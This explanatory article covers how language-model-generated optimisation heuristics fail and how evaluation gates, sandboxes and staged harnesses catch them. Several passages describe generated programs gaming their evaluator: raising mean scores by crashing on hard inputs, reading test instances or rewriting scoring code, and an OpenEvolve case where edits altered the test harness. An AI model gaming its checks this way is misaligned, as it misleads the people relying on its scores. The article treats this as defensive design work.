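# Faulty code in optimisation heuristics written by language models, and the automatic checks used to catch it

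## How language models write optimisation heuristics

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text and code to produce new text one fragment at a time. Since 2023, researchers and companies have used these models to write heuristics, which are procedures that look for a good solution to an optimisation problem without guaranteeing the best one. Heuristics written this way now schedule jobs in Google's data centres and plan walking routes through warehouses. But much of the code that the models write is faulty. Some programs crash, others run for too long, and others return wrong answers that look right. A program that a model has proposed is called a candidate program until it passes automatic checks. Systems that use language models to write heuristics run these checks on every candidate before keeping it.

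### Problems, solutions and heuristics

An optimisation problem asks for the best choice among many, under certain rules. The quantity to make as small or as large as possible is the objective, and the rules are the constraints. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, give the usual form for a combinatorial problem, one in which the choices are discrete:

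minimise f(x), subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, p, where x is a list of whole numbers.

Here x encodes the choice (such as the order of stops on a delivery round), f is the objective, and the g and h are the constraints. In a continuous problem, such as tuning the settings of a controller, x may take any real values. A feasible solution is an x that satisfies every constraint. An instance is one concrete case of a problem, such as planning the delivery round for Tuesday's forty parcels and their addresses.

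The number of feasible solutions often grows exponentially with the size of the instance. Many classical problems are also NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every instance quickly, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Exact algorithms guarantee the best solution but can take far too long on large instances, so heuristics give up that guarantee to run faster.

A metaheuristic is a general search method that programmers can adapt to many problems, unlike heuristics that fit only one. Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, reduce it to a short loop: start from a solution, then repeatedly vary it, score the result, decide whether to move to it, and record the best solution so far, until time runs out. Simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and ant colony optimisation are all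 versions of this loop. They differ mainly in how they vary a solution and when they temporarily accept a worse one.

### Packing six items

Bin packing is a convenient example because a person can do it by hand. The objective is to fit items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, and the constraint is that no bin may hold more than its capacity. In the online version, the items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin immediately and stay there.

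Suppose each bin holds 10 and items of size 4, 6, 5, 3, 7 and 5 arrive in that order. Best fit, a standard rule, puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least room, and opens a new bin only when the item fits nowhere else. A second rule, here called the gap rule, does the same but avoids leaving a gap of 1 or 2, which no item could fill because the smallest has size 3.

| Item | Best fit | Room left in that bin | Gap rule | Room left in that bin |
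|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bin 1 | 6 | bin 1 | 6 |
| 6 | bin 1 | 0 | bin 1 | 0 |
| 5 | bin 2 | 5 | bin 2 | 5 |
| 3 | bin 2 | 2 | bin 3 | 7 |
| 7 | bin 3 | 3 | bin 3 | 0 |
| 5 | bin 4 | 5 | bin 2 | 0 |

Best fit ends with four bins: 4 and 6, 5 and 3, 7 alone, 5 alone. The gap rule ends with three: 4 and 6, 5 and 5, 3 and 7. The sizes add up to 30, so every packing needs at least three bins and the gap rule's result is optimal. Putting the last 5 in with the earlier 5 and 3 would also give three bins, but the packing would be infeasible because that bin would hold 13.

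The gap rule is still only a heuristic. If the list had stopped after the fourth item, best fit would have used two bins and the gap rule three.

A heuristic like this takes very little code. Let s be the size of the item and r the room in a bin, with an empty bin counted as one more bin with r = 10. Best fit gives each bin in which the item fits the score −(r − s) and picks the bin with the highest score. The gap rule subtracts a further 100 from the score whenever r − s is 1 or 2. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", a system in which a language model writes functions of this kind. Each function takes an item and the remaining room in every bin and returns a score for each bin.

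*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* tested a heuristic from FunSearch on a public collection of bin-packing instances, in which bins hold 150 and items range from 20 to 100. According to the paper's supplement, best fit sometimes leaves gaps of 18 or 19, which are too small for any item. The heuristics from FunSearch mostly avoid this. They put an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more room left. On lists of 120 items, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical lower bound, and the FunSearch heuristic used 5.30% more. On lists of 1,000 items, the figures were 4.94% and 2.47%.

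### The loop of proposing and scoring

FunSearch applies the idea of a metaheuristic one level up, using a language model to vary programs. The user supplies a starting program, which may be trivial, and an evaluator, a trusted program that runs each candidate on a set of instances and scores it. The system repeatedly puts two of the better programs found so far, in order of score, into a prompt (the text that the model receives), and the model writes a new version. The evaluator runs this version and discards it if it exceeds the time or memory limits or returns an invalid output. Otherwise, the system stores the program and its score in a database and may use the program in later prompts. This loop is a form of evolutionary search, because high-scoring programs leave more descendants.

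FunSearch lets the user write most of the program by hand as a fixed skeleton, so that the model writes only the part that makes the decisions, such as the scoring function in bin packing. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that this improved the results. One reason they gave was that a model rewriting the whole program has more opportunities to make a mistake that ruins it. They also wanted a score with many grades, because a pass-or-fail score does not distinguish a slightly better program from a slightly worse one, which leaves the search with no small improvements to build on.

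The published results came from about a million samples per problem, drawn from a fast model rather than a slower, more capable one. Nobody could read that many programs, so the evaluator alone had to separate good code from bad.

Later systems cut the number of attempts or widened what the model writes. *Evolution of Heuristics* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores each heuristic's code with a short plain-language description, called a "thought". The model writes the thought first and then the code that implements it. Depending on the prompt, it tries to make a heuristic as different as possible from the parent heuristics, choose new parameter values or remove redundant parts. For bin packing, the search took 2,000 requests to the model. On lists of 5,000 items, the heuristics developed with both thoughts and code used on average 0.66% more bins than the lower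 bound, compared with 2.57% more for those developed with code alone.

*LLaMEA* (van Stein and Bäck, 2025) moved from single functions to complete metaheuristics for continuous problems. It keeps one parent program at a time, asks the model to refine or redesign it, and runs the new program on a standard set of 24 test functions. A program that crashes gets a score of zero, the worst possible, and the next prompt can include information about the error so that the model can correct it. In tests with five variables, several of the resulting algorithms beat strong methods designed by people.

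Google DeepMind's announcement of *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that can rewrite entire codebases. The system pairs a fast model, which suggests many ideas, with a more powerful one, which suggests fewer but better ones. It wrote a short scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule had been in use for over a year when the announcement was published, and Google DeepMind says it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faulty rule there could do damage on a similar scale.

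### Use in 2026

Google put AlphaEvolve, which began as a research method, on general sale to its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that the customer supplies a seed program, marked to show which parts the system may change, and an evaluator that compiles, tests and scores the candidate programs. The evaluator runs on the customer's own machines. Google's service sends it candidates and receives scores back, so the quality of the checking depends on the customer.

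The logistics company FM Logistic reports that AlphaEvolve found warehouse routes 10.4% better than those of an already optimised system. The payments company Klarna used it to test nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, aiming to speed up the training of one of its models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account of the system's first year, reports that Google engineers have used it on the rules for what a cache discards and on the heuristics by which the database Spanner reorganises stored data. The Spanner change cut unnecessary writes to storage by 20%. All these numbers come from Google and its customers. InfoQ notes in *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* that there are no independent benchmarks, and that the method suits only code whose quality a program can measure.

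*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve outside Google. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) applies the same approach to managing computer systems. Its case studies include meeting a deadline using cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any moment, and ordering database transactions.

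In the systems described so far, the model normally writes each candidate in a single request and cannot run anything while it writes. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single request with an agent, a model that works through many steps using tools. Between submissions to the evaluator, the agent writes its own test scripts, makes up instances and measures how its program behaves on them. It cannot see the official instances. The agents produced better heuristics on average than the same system with these experiments switched off, both on bin packing and on a job-shop scheduling problem, and with each of three models.

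General coding agents can do related work on mature software. *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)*, from Heidelberg University's Algorithm Engineering Group, reports that an agent's changes made a program for finding minimum cuts in networks run 8.9 times faster. The group checked every change it kept against the output of the original code. This demanding check was possible only because a trusted program already existed. A new heuristic for bin packing has no original to match, because it is meant to give different and better answers.

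### Hallucinated code and unverified code

A language model picks each fragment of text according to how likely it is to follow what came before. Chacón Sartori and colleagues note that likely text is not necessarily feasible or correct, so the output can be malformed, fail to run, or violate the constraints. Scientific American reported that Bernardino Romera-Paredes called the model in FunSearch a "creativity engine" and said that some of its programs were too incorrect even to run.

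Hallucinated code looks plausible but relies on something false, such as a library function that does not exist or a wrong assumption about the problem. The gap rule would rest on a wrong assumption if the input included items of size 1 and 2. Unverified code is code that nobody has shown to be correct, though it may be. The gap rule and a hallucinated rule are both unverified when a model first writes them. Running the program once exposes a call to a missing function, because the program stops with an error. The wrong assumption about item sizes is found only if someone tries a list that contains small items.

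A computer can test a program by running it, whereas a reader has to check a claim in prose, such as the date of a theorem, against an outside source. Suppose that a model writes the gap rule incorrectly, subtracting the 100 for every gap below 3, including a gap of zero. The code still reads sensibly, runs without error and never overfills a bin, but it penalises perfect fits. On the six items above, it uses five bins, the first holding 4 and 3 and the others holding 6, 5, 7 and 5 separately. The evaluator can rank the program below best fit by counting the bins, without locating the error.

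Optimisation suits this kind of test unusually well. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose problems that are "easy to evaluate" though "hard to solve". For example, finding the smallest number of bins can be very difficult, but counting the bins in a given packing and adding up their contents takes an instant. This difference is their basis for the field's founding claim, that the evaluator "guards against confabulations and incorrect ideas". They also call confabulations hallucinations, and Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) use "hallucinations" when they repeat the claim for a general audience in *FunSearch*.

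An automatic check guarantees more when the user needs only a program's output than when the user needs the program itself. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with three positions along each axis such that no three of the points lie in a line. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. A computer can test all of the set's roughly 22 million triples, and if they pass, the set is valid regardless of how the program that produced it works. In bin packing, the user needs the program itself to run on new lists of items. FunSearch evolved its heuristic for the public collection on 20 generated lists of 120 items each and used another 20 lists to choose among the results. The evaluator could verify the packings of those lists. Extending that assurance to all other lists means assuming that they resemble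 the old ones and that the score covered everything the user cares about, since a search will exploit whatever the evaluator fails to measure.

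## The ways generated heuristics fail, and how often

A candidate program can fail before the quality of its answers matters. *Fully Automated Generation of Combinatorial Optimisation Systems Using Large Language Models* (Karapetyan, 2025) sorts the possible failures into seven classes. The system it describes aims to work without a human expert, so automatic tests have to catch every mistake. The user describes a problem in English, and a language model writes the code to read an instance, check a solution and run the search.

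*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2025) classifies faults in general programming code by their nature and likely origin. Mapping faults confuse the types or structures of data, for example when a program tries to read the eleventh entry of a list of ten. Naming faults refer to a variable or module that does not exist. Resource faults exceed a limit on memory, the size of numbers or repetition. In logic faults, the code either gives a wrong result (logic deviation) or degenerates into repetition and gibberish (logic breakdown).

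The table roughly matches these categories to Karapetyan's classes. The examples are hypothetical and use the same bins of 10, item size s and remaining room r as before.

| Karapetyan's class | Example from bin packing | Nearest CodeHalu category |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong response format | The model describes the gap rule in a paragraph and gives no code | Logic breakdown, if the text is gibberish |
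| Code that does not compile | A closing bracket is missing | Logic breakdown, if repetition caused it |
| Wrong interface | The function accepts only the item's size, but the evaluator also passes it the room in each bin | None |
| Run-time error | The function divides by r − s, which is zero for a perfect fit | Mapping, naming or resource |
| Infeasible solution | The program puts items of 5, 5 and 3 into one bin | Logic deviation |
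| No end within the time limit | The program draws random packings until one is feasible | Resource |
| Feasible but unreasonable output | The program opens a new bin for every item | Logic deviation |

Static tests, which examine code without running it, can catch a wrong format, a compile error or a wrong interface. Run-time errors, infeasible solutions and overruns need dynamic tests, which run the program on sample instances. Karapetyan names no test for output that is feasible but unreasonable. He calls all seven classes hallucinations, which is a loose use of the word, since a missing bracket involves nothing false.

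Tian and colleagues could compare each program's output with a known correct one. Heuristics have no such output to match, so their logic deviations are either answers that break a constraint or answers that are allowed but poor. Tian and colleagues tested 17 models on samples for logic deviation, and between 78% and 100% of each model's programs gave wrong results. These rates are not typical, because the researchers chose tasks that models had often failed.

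### Failures visible without running the code

Syntax errors are rare in ordinary code from language models. Tian and colleagues tested 105,958 programs from 16 models and found an average syntax-error rate of 0.20%. Syntax errors still occur in generated heuristics. *MeLA* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists thirteen example error messages from such heuristics. Six are syntax errors, and four of those read "'[' was never closed".

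An unclosed bracket may be a slip, or the model's output may have ended too early. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics-Guided Automatic Tensorization for Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, used language models to rewrite existing optimisation algorithms to run on graphics processors. In 50 single-request attempts on ten algorithms from outside the study's main collection, 15 programs failed the syntax check. Many of these broke off in the middle of an expression, an import, a function call or a piece of text. Tian and colleagues describe a model that repeated a function call until it reached its output limit. Python reported a syntax error, although the real fault was the repetition.

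A static interface test compares the names and parameters of functions with those the evaluator expects, but in Python it cannot check whether the body of a function uses its inputs correctly. Qiu and colleagues met this problem when they used Evolution of Heuristics to choose course material for students. When the prompt described the problem in one sentence, 5% of the heuristics ran, compared with 75% when the description was long, so much of the 95% failure rate came from the prompt. The long description included an instruction to write `data_al.lb` for the lower bounds and never `data_al['lb']`. Both forms are legal Python, but only the first works with the object that the evaluator passes. The long description also prescribed the algorithm's structure and return value, so the notation explains only part of the improvement.

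### Failures that appear only on running

*HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark from Cornell, Harvard and NVIDIA, prints several error messages from generated programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's program imported OR-Tools, an optimisation library, although the prompt listed the installed libraries, and it stopped with "No module named 'ortools'". LLaMA 4 Maverick's program changed a graph while looping over it, which caused the error "dictionary changed size during iteration". Another program had an unmatched parenthesis in a loop condition, which a compile check would have found earlier.

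A test run reveals a run-time error only if a test instance makes the program execute the faulty code. For example, a program written by OpenAI's o4-mini failed with the message "'module' object is not callable" because it called the module random as if it were a function. The faulty line began "if len(ci) > 1 and random() < 0.1", and Python evaluates the part after "and" only if the part before it is true. The program would therefore never reach the mistake on an instance where every list ci has a single entry. Similarly, the division by r − s in the table fails only when an item fits perfectly.

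Liang and colleagues traced the causes of run-time failures in code from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Of 42 programs that had failed while many others were running, 23 ran normally when rerun one at a time, and eight of those reached the required quality. The gate would have falsely rejected usable programs because of the load on the machine. The other 19 failed again. Of these, 18 misused a library function or mixed up the types, shapes or indices of arrays. Five of the 18 tried to find the position of the largest entry in an array of true-or-false values, an operation that the PyTorch library does not support. The remaining program tried to solve a system of equations that had no unique solution.

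A program that returns an infeasible solution gives no error message. One of HeuriGym's problems asks for delivery routes in which each pickup comes before its drop-off and every stop falls within a time window. Five of the nine models tested never produced a feasible set of routes in ten attempts, although their programs returned output for at least 80% of the instances. Only a separate check of the constraints showed that the routes were infeasible. In Karapetyan's system, the model writes this check as well as the heuristic, so the system first tests the check on example solutions supplied by the user.

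Karapetyan gives two examples of programs that may never finish. One waits for user input. The other draws random solutions until it finds a feasible one, and small tests can easily miss this problem. With the earlier items 4, 6, 5, 3, 7 and 5 and three bins of 10, the only packing that works pairs 4 with 6, 5 with 5, and 3 with 7. If the program drops each item into a random bin, 6 of the 3⁶ = 729 possible assignments are feasible, so it needs about 122 tries on average and finishes at once. With ten copies of the list and thirty bins, still only the same pairs fit, but the chance of success on each try falls to about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴, so the program would in practice never finish.

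Sensible algorithms can also run out of time. On a chip-design problem in HeuriGym, o4-mini's first program listed every way to group the parts of a circuit before choosing among them. Its answers were good, but the number of groupings grew exponentially, and the program returned output for only 52% of the instances within ten seconds.

### Missing and invented packages

A missing package is a security risk when the package does not exist anywhere. Python programmers install packages by name from a public index, and anyone can register an unused name. If models keep generating the same plausible name, an attacker can register it and fill the package with malicious code. A person or coding agent that installs the missing package to fix the error then runs the attacker's code.

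OR-Tools is a real library that was not installed on the test machine. An invented name would have produced the same kind of message, so the error alone does not show whether the missing library is real and harmless or invented and dangerous. An evaluator avoids the risk if it has a fixed set of libraries and treats every other import as a failure, because it never downloads anything. The risk returns if a repair loop is allowed to install packages.

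Tian and colleagues measured a slightly broader fault, covering imports of modules that do not exist and failures to load modules from other locations. On 530 samples chosen for this fault, ten of the 17 models never produced it, GPT-4 produced it in 0.57% of cases, and LLaMA-2-7B in 71%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Tian and colleagues leave the security question to sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach.

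### Programs that run, obey the rules and are still poor

Karapetyan tested his generators on four problems with ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, giving each generated program 100 seconds per instance. The models are too old for the results to be a good guide to current failure rates, but they show how poor a working program can be. One problem was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. When ChatGPT 3.5 could choose any method, its program passed the tests but produced tours that were on average 1,157% longer than the best possible.

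Karapetyan got much better tours from a second version, in which the model wrote only the code for making small random changes to a solution. A fixed framework combined these changes into a search and tuned the combination on five training instances. With this version, the same model's tours were 16.9% too long. In a third version, the model translated the problem into equations for Gurobi, a commercial solver. This gave optimal answers for a simple assignment problem, but ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.1 both failed to produce a working program for a harder variant of the travelling salesman problem.

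An acceptable score on one problem can also hide a fault. Liang and colleagues studied converted versions of 48 algorithms that balance several objectives at once. They kept one version of each algorithm, and all 48 had run without crashing and passed a quality threshold on a single test problem. They then compared these versions with the originals on 40 problems, measuring the average distance between the ideal set of trade-offs and the set that each algorithm found. The new version was clearly worse in 224 of 1,904 valid comparisons (12%). The standard was lenient, since a version failed only if its distance was both more than three times the original's and more than 0.10 above it. Liang and colleagues suggest that small deviations in steps such as selecting survivors can accumulate differently from one problem to another.

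### Results by stage in HeuriGym

*HeuriGym* separates failures by how far a program gets. Its nine problems come from four fields:

- **Chip design:** scheduling operations, covering a logic circuit with standard components, and planning the paths of wires.
- **Compilers:** choosing the cheapest of many equivalent programs, and dividing the work of a neural network among several processors.
- **Biology:** designing protein sequences, and finding errors in family genetic records.
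- **Logistics:** assigning flights to airline crews, and planning pickups and deliveries.

The benchmark excludes famous problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because a model may have memorised their solutions. The models receive only a description of the problem and the name of the function to write, and must produce the rest, typically more than 300 lines of Python. After each attempt they see the error messages, the result of the feasibility check and the scores on about five small instances, and can then revise the program.

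A program passes the first stage if it runs and can read and write files. It passes the second if it produces output in the right format within the time limit, which is 10 seconds for six of the problems, 60 for two and 300 for wire planning. It passes the third if the solution is feasible. For each stage s, the benchmark reports

SOLVEₛ@i = (number of instances that pass stage s in at least one of the first i attempts) / N,

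where N is the number of instances, 218 over all nine problems. The table gives the percentages after one attempt and after ten.

| Model | Runs, 1 attempt | Gives output, 1 | Feasible, 1 | Runs, 10 attempts | Gives output, 10 | Feasible, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 100.0 | 93.1 | 53.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 44.0 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.9 | 56.4 | 25.2 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 67.4 |
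| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 42.7 | 20.2 | 100.0 | 89.4 | 65.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.1 | 41.3 | 9.2 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 66.1 | 14.2 | 100.0 | 87.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.6 | 56.0 | 38.5 | 100.0 | 86.2 | 45.9 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 13.3 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 85.3 | 84.9 | 35.8 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 61.9 | 40.4 | 20.6 | 99.5 | 78.4 | 33.9 |

Averaged over the nine models, the first program did not run on 34% of the instances, ran without usable output on 14%, and gave an infeasible solution on 26%. After ten attempts, these figures were 2%, 10% and 33%. Error messages helped the models fix nearly all the crashes, and infeasible solutions became the main failure. The ten-attempt figures somewhat understate the failures a user would see with one program for all instances, because an instance counts as solved if any of the ten programs solved it.

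Global routing is the task of planning wires to connect many groups of points across a chip without overloading any region. After ten attempts, none of the nine models had produced a feasible solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini-high had each returned output for every instance, but four of the other six had produced no output.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, Evolution of Heuristics and two related systems found feasible solutions for 48% to 50% of the instances, compared with 65% for the simple loop of attempts and feedback. *HeuriGym* attributes this mainly to these systems not passing error messages and constraint violations back to the model. The systems were also built for functions of fewer than 20 lines.

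The failure rate also depends on how randomly the model chooses its text. Eight of the models could be compared at the least random setting and a much more random one. For seven of them, the best program found feasible solutions to fewer instances at the more random setting, though the solutions it did find were usually better. Raising the randomness to get more varied ideas is therefore likely to produce more broken programs.

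### Failure rates up to 2026

A long evolutionary search can still succeed when many of the programs it generates fail. *Automated Algorithm Design for Auto-Tuning Optimizers* (Willemsen, van Stein and van Werkhoven, October 2025) used LLaMEA to write procedures that search for the fastest settings of programs on graphics processors. It reported that about 25% of the generated procedures failed, across 4,000 requests to o4-mini. This figure includes invalid code, run-time errors and runs longer than five minutes, but not poor procedures, which get low scores instead. Infeasible settings were less of a danger than in HeuriGym, because the prompt included example code for repairing them.

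LLaMEA discarded failed candidates and continued. Each round produced twelve new candidates. If each failed independently with probability 0.25, all twelve would fail about once in 17 million rounds (0.25¹²). The experiment had only a few hundred rounds, yet Willemsen and colleagues found LLaMEA's error feedback consistently effective in the rare rounds in which every candidate failed. This suggests that failures cluster, perhaps because candidates in the same round share a mistake.

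How often generated heuristics run can depend as much on the problem and the surrounding system as on the model. Qiu and colleagues used one version of DeepSeek-V3 throughout, with three runs of 50 or 100 heuristics for each combination of system and problem. With Evolution of Heuristics, 89% of the heuristics for bin packing ran, but 53% of those for placing wireless sensors did. With ReEvo, the share that ran ranged from 97% for bin packing to 41% for choosing course material. With MeLA, which sends failed code back to the model for correction, it stayed between 93% and 99% on all four problems.

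Liang and colleagues published the newest rates in September 2026. For each of 48 algorithms, they made five attempts with each model and method. In the simple method, the model wrote the program in one request. Their own system, EvoCoCo, first analysed the original algorithm, then generated six versions, repaired those that failed and selected one. Each row of the table shows where 240 attempts ended. Failures on running include programs that exceeded the 60-second limit.

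| Model | Method | Syntax error | Failure on running | Ran, but poor results | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | One request | 1 | 64 | 27 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | One request | 0 | 156 | 19 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | EvoCoCo | 2 | 35 | 46 | 157 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One request | 0 | 177 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | EvoCoCo | 7 | 42 | 48 | 143 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One request | 0 | 151 | 25 | 64 |
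| Gemini 3 Flash | EvoCoCo | 0 | 16 | 35 | 189 |

Syntax errors had almost disappeared from this main collection, with one in 960 single-request attempts, but crashes and overruns still accounted for 85% of the failures among those attempts. The 15 broken programs out of 50 in the study's smaller test show that syntax errors can return when the source code is unfamiliar or the output is cut short.

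For the three models tested with both methods, EvoCoCo reduced the number of programs that failed when run from 484 to 93 out of 720 attempts. The number that ran but gave poor results rose from 67 to 129, because programs that would previously have crashed now ran far enough for their results to be judged. Repair appears to be a major cause of the improvement. In a separate test on 12 of the algorithms, removing repair reduced the share of programs that ran from 98% to 60%.

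These figures do not isolate the effect of stronger models. Liang and colleagues had models translate existing algorithms, whereas HeuriGym required new ones. Liang and colleagues also ran the Gemini and DeepSeek models at minimal or low reasoning effort, so the crash rates are probably higher than they would be with more reasoning. HeuriGym compares models on the same tasks. Every first program from o4-mini-high ran, compared with 62% for LLaMA 3.3, yet o4-mini-high's first programs still gave infeasible solutions on 40% of the instances. Better models and repair loops both remove failures that produce an error message, so more of the remaining failures are infeasible or poor answers, which only a check of the output can detect.

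## The evaluation gate step by step

An evaluation gate is the set of automatic checks that a candidate program must pass. Most gates turn the model's text into code, run the code in a closed environment, test the output and compute a score. A gate also needs a rule for programs that fail. It can discard them, send them back to the model or keep them with a bad score.

### From text to a runnable program

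A model's reply may contain explanations as well as code. *Evaluator*, the documentation of a FunSearch-style system, describes how that system extracts the code. The system looks for marker tags or a formatted code block, and uses the raw text if it finds neither. It then checks that the result is valid Python syntax and inserts the new function into a fixed evaluation script, which plays the same role as FunSearch's skeleton.

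Systems that accept whole programs have to find the right function to call. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) shows the code for an evaluator that loads the candidate, looks for a function named `run_algorithm` and reports an error if there is none. If the function exists, the evaluator calls it with a 100-second time limit. Loading a Python program executes every line outside a function, so some of the candidate's code runs before this check. To check for the function before any code runs, an evaluator has to parse the program without loading it.

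### FunSearch's evaluator

Romera-Paredes and colleagues published FunSearch's evaluator as pseudocode. In plain form, it works like this:

```
for each test input:
    run the candidate on this input in a sandbox, for at most 30 seconds
    if it ran without an error,
       and it does not call an earlier version of itself,
       and its output is not empty:
           record the output as the score for this input

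if there is at least one recorded score:
    store the program together with its scores
```

The sandbox returns the program's output and a yes-or-no value indicating whether the program ran without a syntax or run-time error. FunSearch has no separate compile step, so a missing bracket shows up as a failed run. Users can change the default 30-second limit.

The rule about earlier versions relates to how FunSearch builds its prompts. A prompt shows the parent functions under numbered names, such as `heuristic_v0` and `heuristic_v1`, and ends with the first line of `heuristic_v2` for the model to complete. The model could write a single line that calls `heuristic_v1`. The resulting function would contain no heuristic of its own and would stop working once the system separated it from its parent.

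This procedure is the same for bin packing as for any other problem. The user's scoring code has to return an empty result when a solution breaks a constraint, and the evaluator accepts any other output as a score. If the user leaves a constraint out of the scoring code, the gate does not enforce it.

The last condition is lenient. According to the paper's main text, FunSearch discards incorrect programs, but the pseudocode discards only the failed runs and keeps any program that succeeds on at least one input. In the bin-packing experiment with 20 training lists, a program could fail on 19 and still enter the database. The rule makes more sense for cap sets, where the test inputs are numbers of dimensions. A function that works in six dimensions but runs out of time in eight may still be worth improving.

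The leniency causes trouble when FunSearch combines a program's recorded scores into one number. Romera-Paredes and colleagues give the mean as an example. A failed input has no recorded score, so it does not lower the mean, and a program can even raise its mean by crashing on the hardest lists.

In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026), the candidates are programs that build machine-learning models, and the evaluator scores each one on several splits of the data. If a candidate fails on even one split, runs out of time or returns an invalid number, the evaluator gives it the worst possible score overall.

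Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, use a rule that falls between these two. Their system evolves heuristics for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A task that the planner fails to solve counts as zero, which lowers the heuristic's average score but does not disqualify it. To save time, the evaluator skips the remaining tasks in a family after one failure and counts them as failures too.

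### What a sandbox must block

A system that tests thousands of candidates runs code that nobody has read. Romera-Paredes and colleagues use a sandbox to prevent unwanted actions, such as connecting to the internet or using too much memory, and to stop programs that would run for too long or forever.

File access is another risk. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that generated code tried to read and write local files during their experiments with *QUBE*, a variant of FunSearch. They then restricted disk access and ran the code in "safe namespaces", which limit the names a program can refer to. The attempts were not necessarily malicious, since ordinary Python code often loads data from files or saves results to them.

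In an evaluation gate, file access puts the scores at risk as well as the machine. A program that can read the test instances can contain answers tailored to them, and one that can write files can alter the evaluator or the stored scores. Network access would let a program download a malicious package or send private data elsewhere. Without a memory limit, one program can slow down or crash others on the same machine, which leads to false rejections like those Liang and colleagues found under heavy load.

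Stronger isolation usually takes more time. The system in *Evaluator* tests functions on large graphs, and loading a graph with a million nodes takes about two minutes. To avoid reloading it for every candidate, the evaluator forks, making a near-instant copy of its own process. The copy limits its memory to 1 GB, runs the candidate and sends back the result. The evaluator kills the copy after 30 seconds. The procedure adds about 40 milliseconds to each test.

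The candidate runs in a copy of the evaluator process, so the evaluator keeps running if the candidate crashes, and the candidate's changes to memory don't affect the original process. But the copy contains everything that was in the evaluator's memory, so the candidate can read the test graphs. The documentation describes limits on memory and time but none on files or the network.

NVIDIA's *Sandbox for code execution* describes a container, a common way to separate a program from the rest of a machine. NVIDIA warns that its container is "not fully secure" and recommends a virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer. It also advises users to give the code no special privileges and no external network access unless the task needs it.

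A sandbox does not protect the scoring code if that code is inside it with the candidate. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenEvolve was used to evolve rules for what a language model should discard from its store of intermediate results. Edits were supposed to stay within one region of a file, but OpenEvolve did not enforce this, so they could also change the surrounding code that ran the test. The study links this flaw to a drift in one of its runs after iteration 1,073. A safer design keeps the scoring code in a separate process and a separate file that the candidate cannot change.

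### The staged harness in AlphaEvolve

FunSearch checks in a single call whether a program runs, whether its answer is valid and how good the answer is. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends splitting the harness, which is the customer's evaluator, into three stages. The table adds a hypothetical bin-packing test for each stage.

| Stage | What the harness does | Test for bin packing | After a failure |
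|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Checks syntax and security without running the main logic | The code parses and imports only permitted libraries | The harness returns a huge flat penalty, such as −10¹², and skips the other stages |
| Verification | Runs functional tests in an isolated environment | The packing is correct on five short lists | The penalty depends on the share of tests failed |
| Evaluation | Measures performance | The number of bins on 20 long lists | The program gets a low score |

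Running the quickest checks first saves computing time. Under FunSearch's pseudocode, an evaluator tries a program with a missing bracket on all 20 lists, and a program that never finishes runs for the full 30 seconds on each, or ten minutes in all. A staged harness would reject the first program without running it and could stop the second while testing it on a short list.

Validation can also include deciding whether the code should run at all. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* lists security reviews, compliance rules and checks on outside software as part of this decision. Such a check could block an invented package name before anything tries to install it.

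FunSearch has no direct counterpart to the verification step. The short tests used in verification can target situations that are rare in the performance data, such as an empty list or an item that exactly fills a bin. These cases are small enough for a person to work out what a correct program should do.

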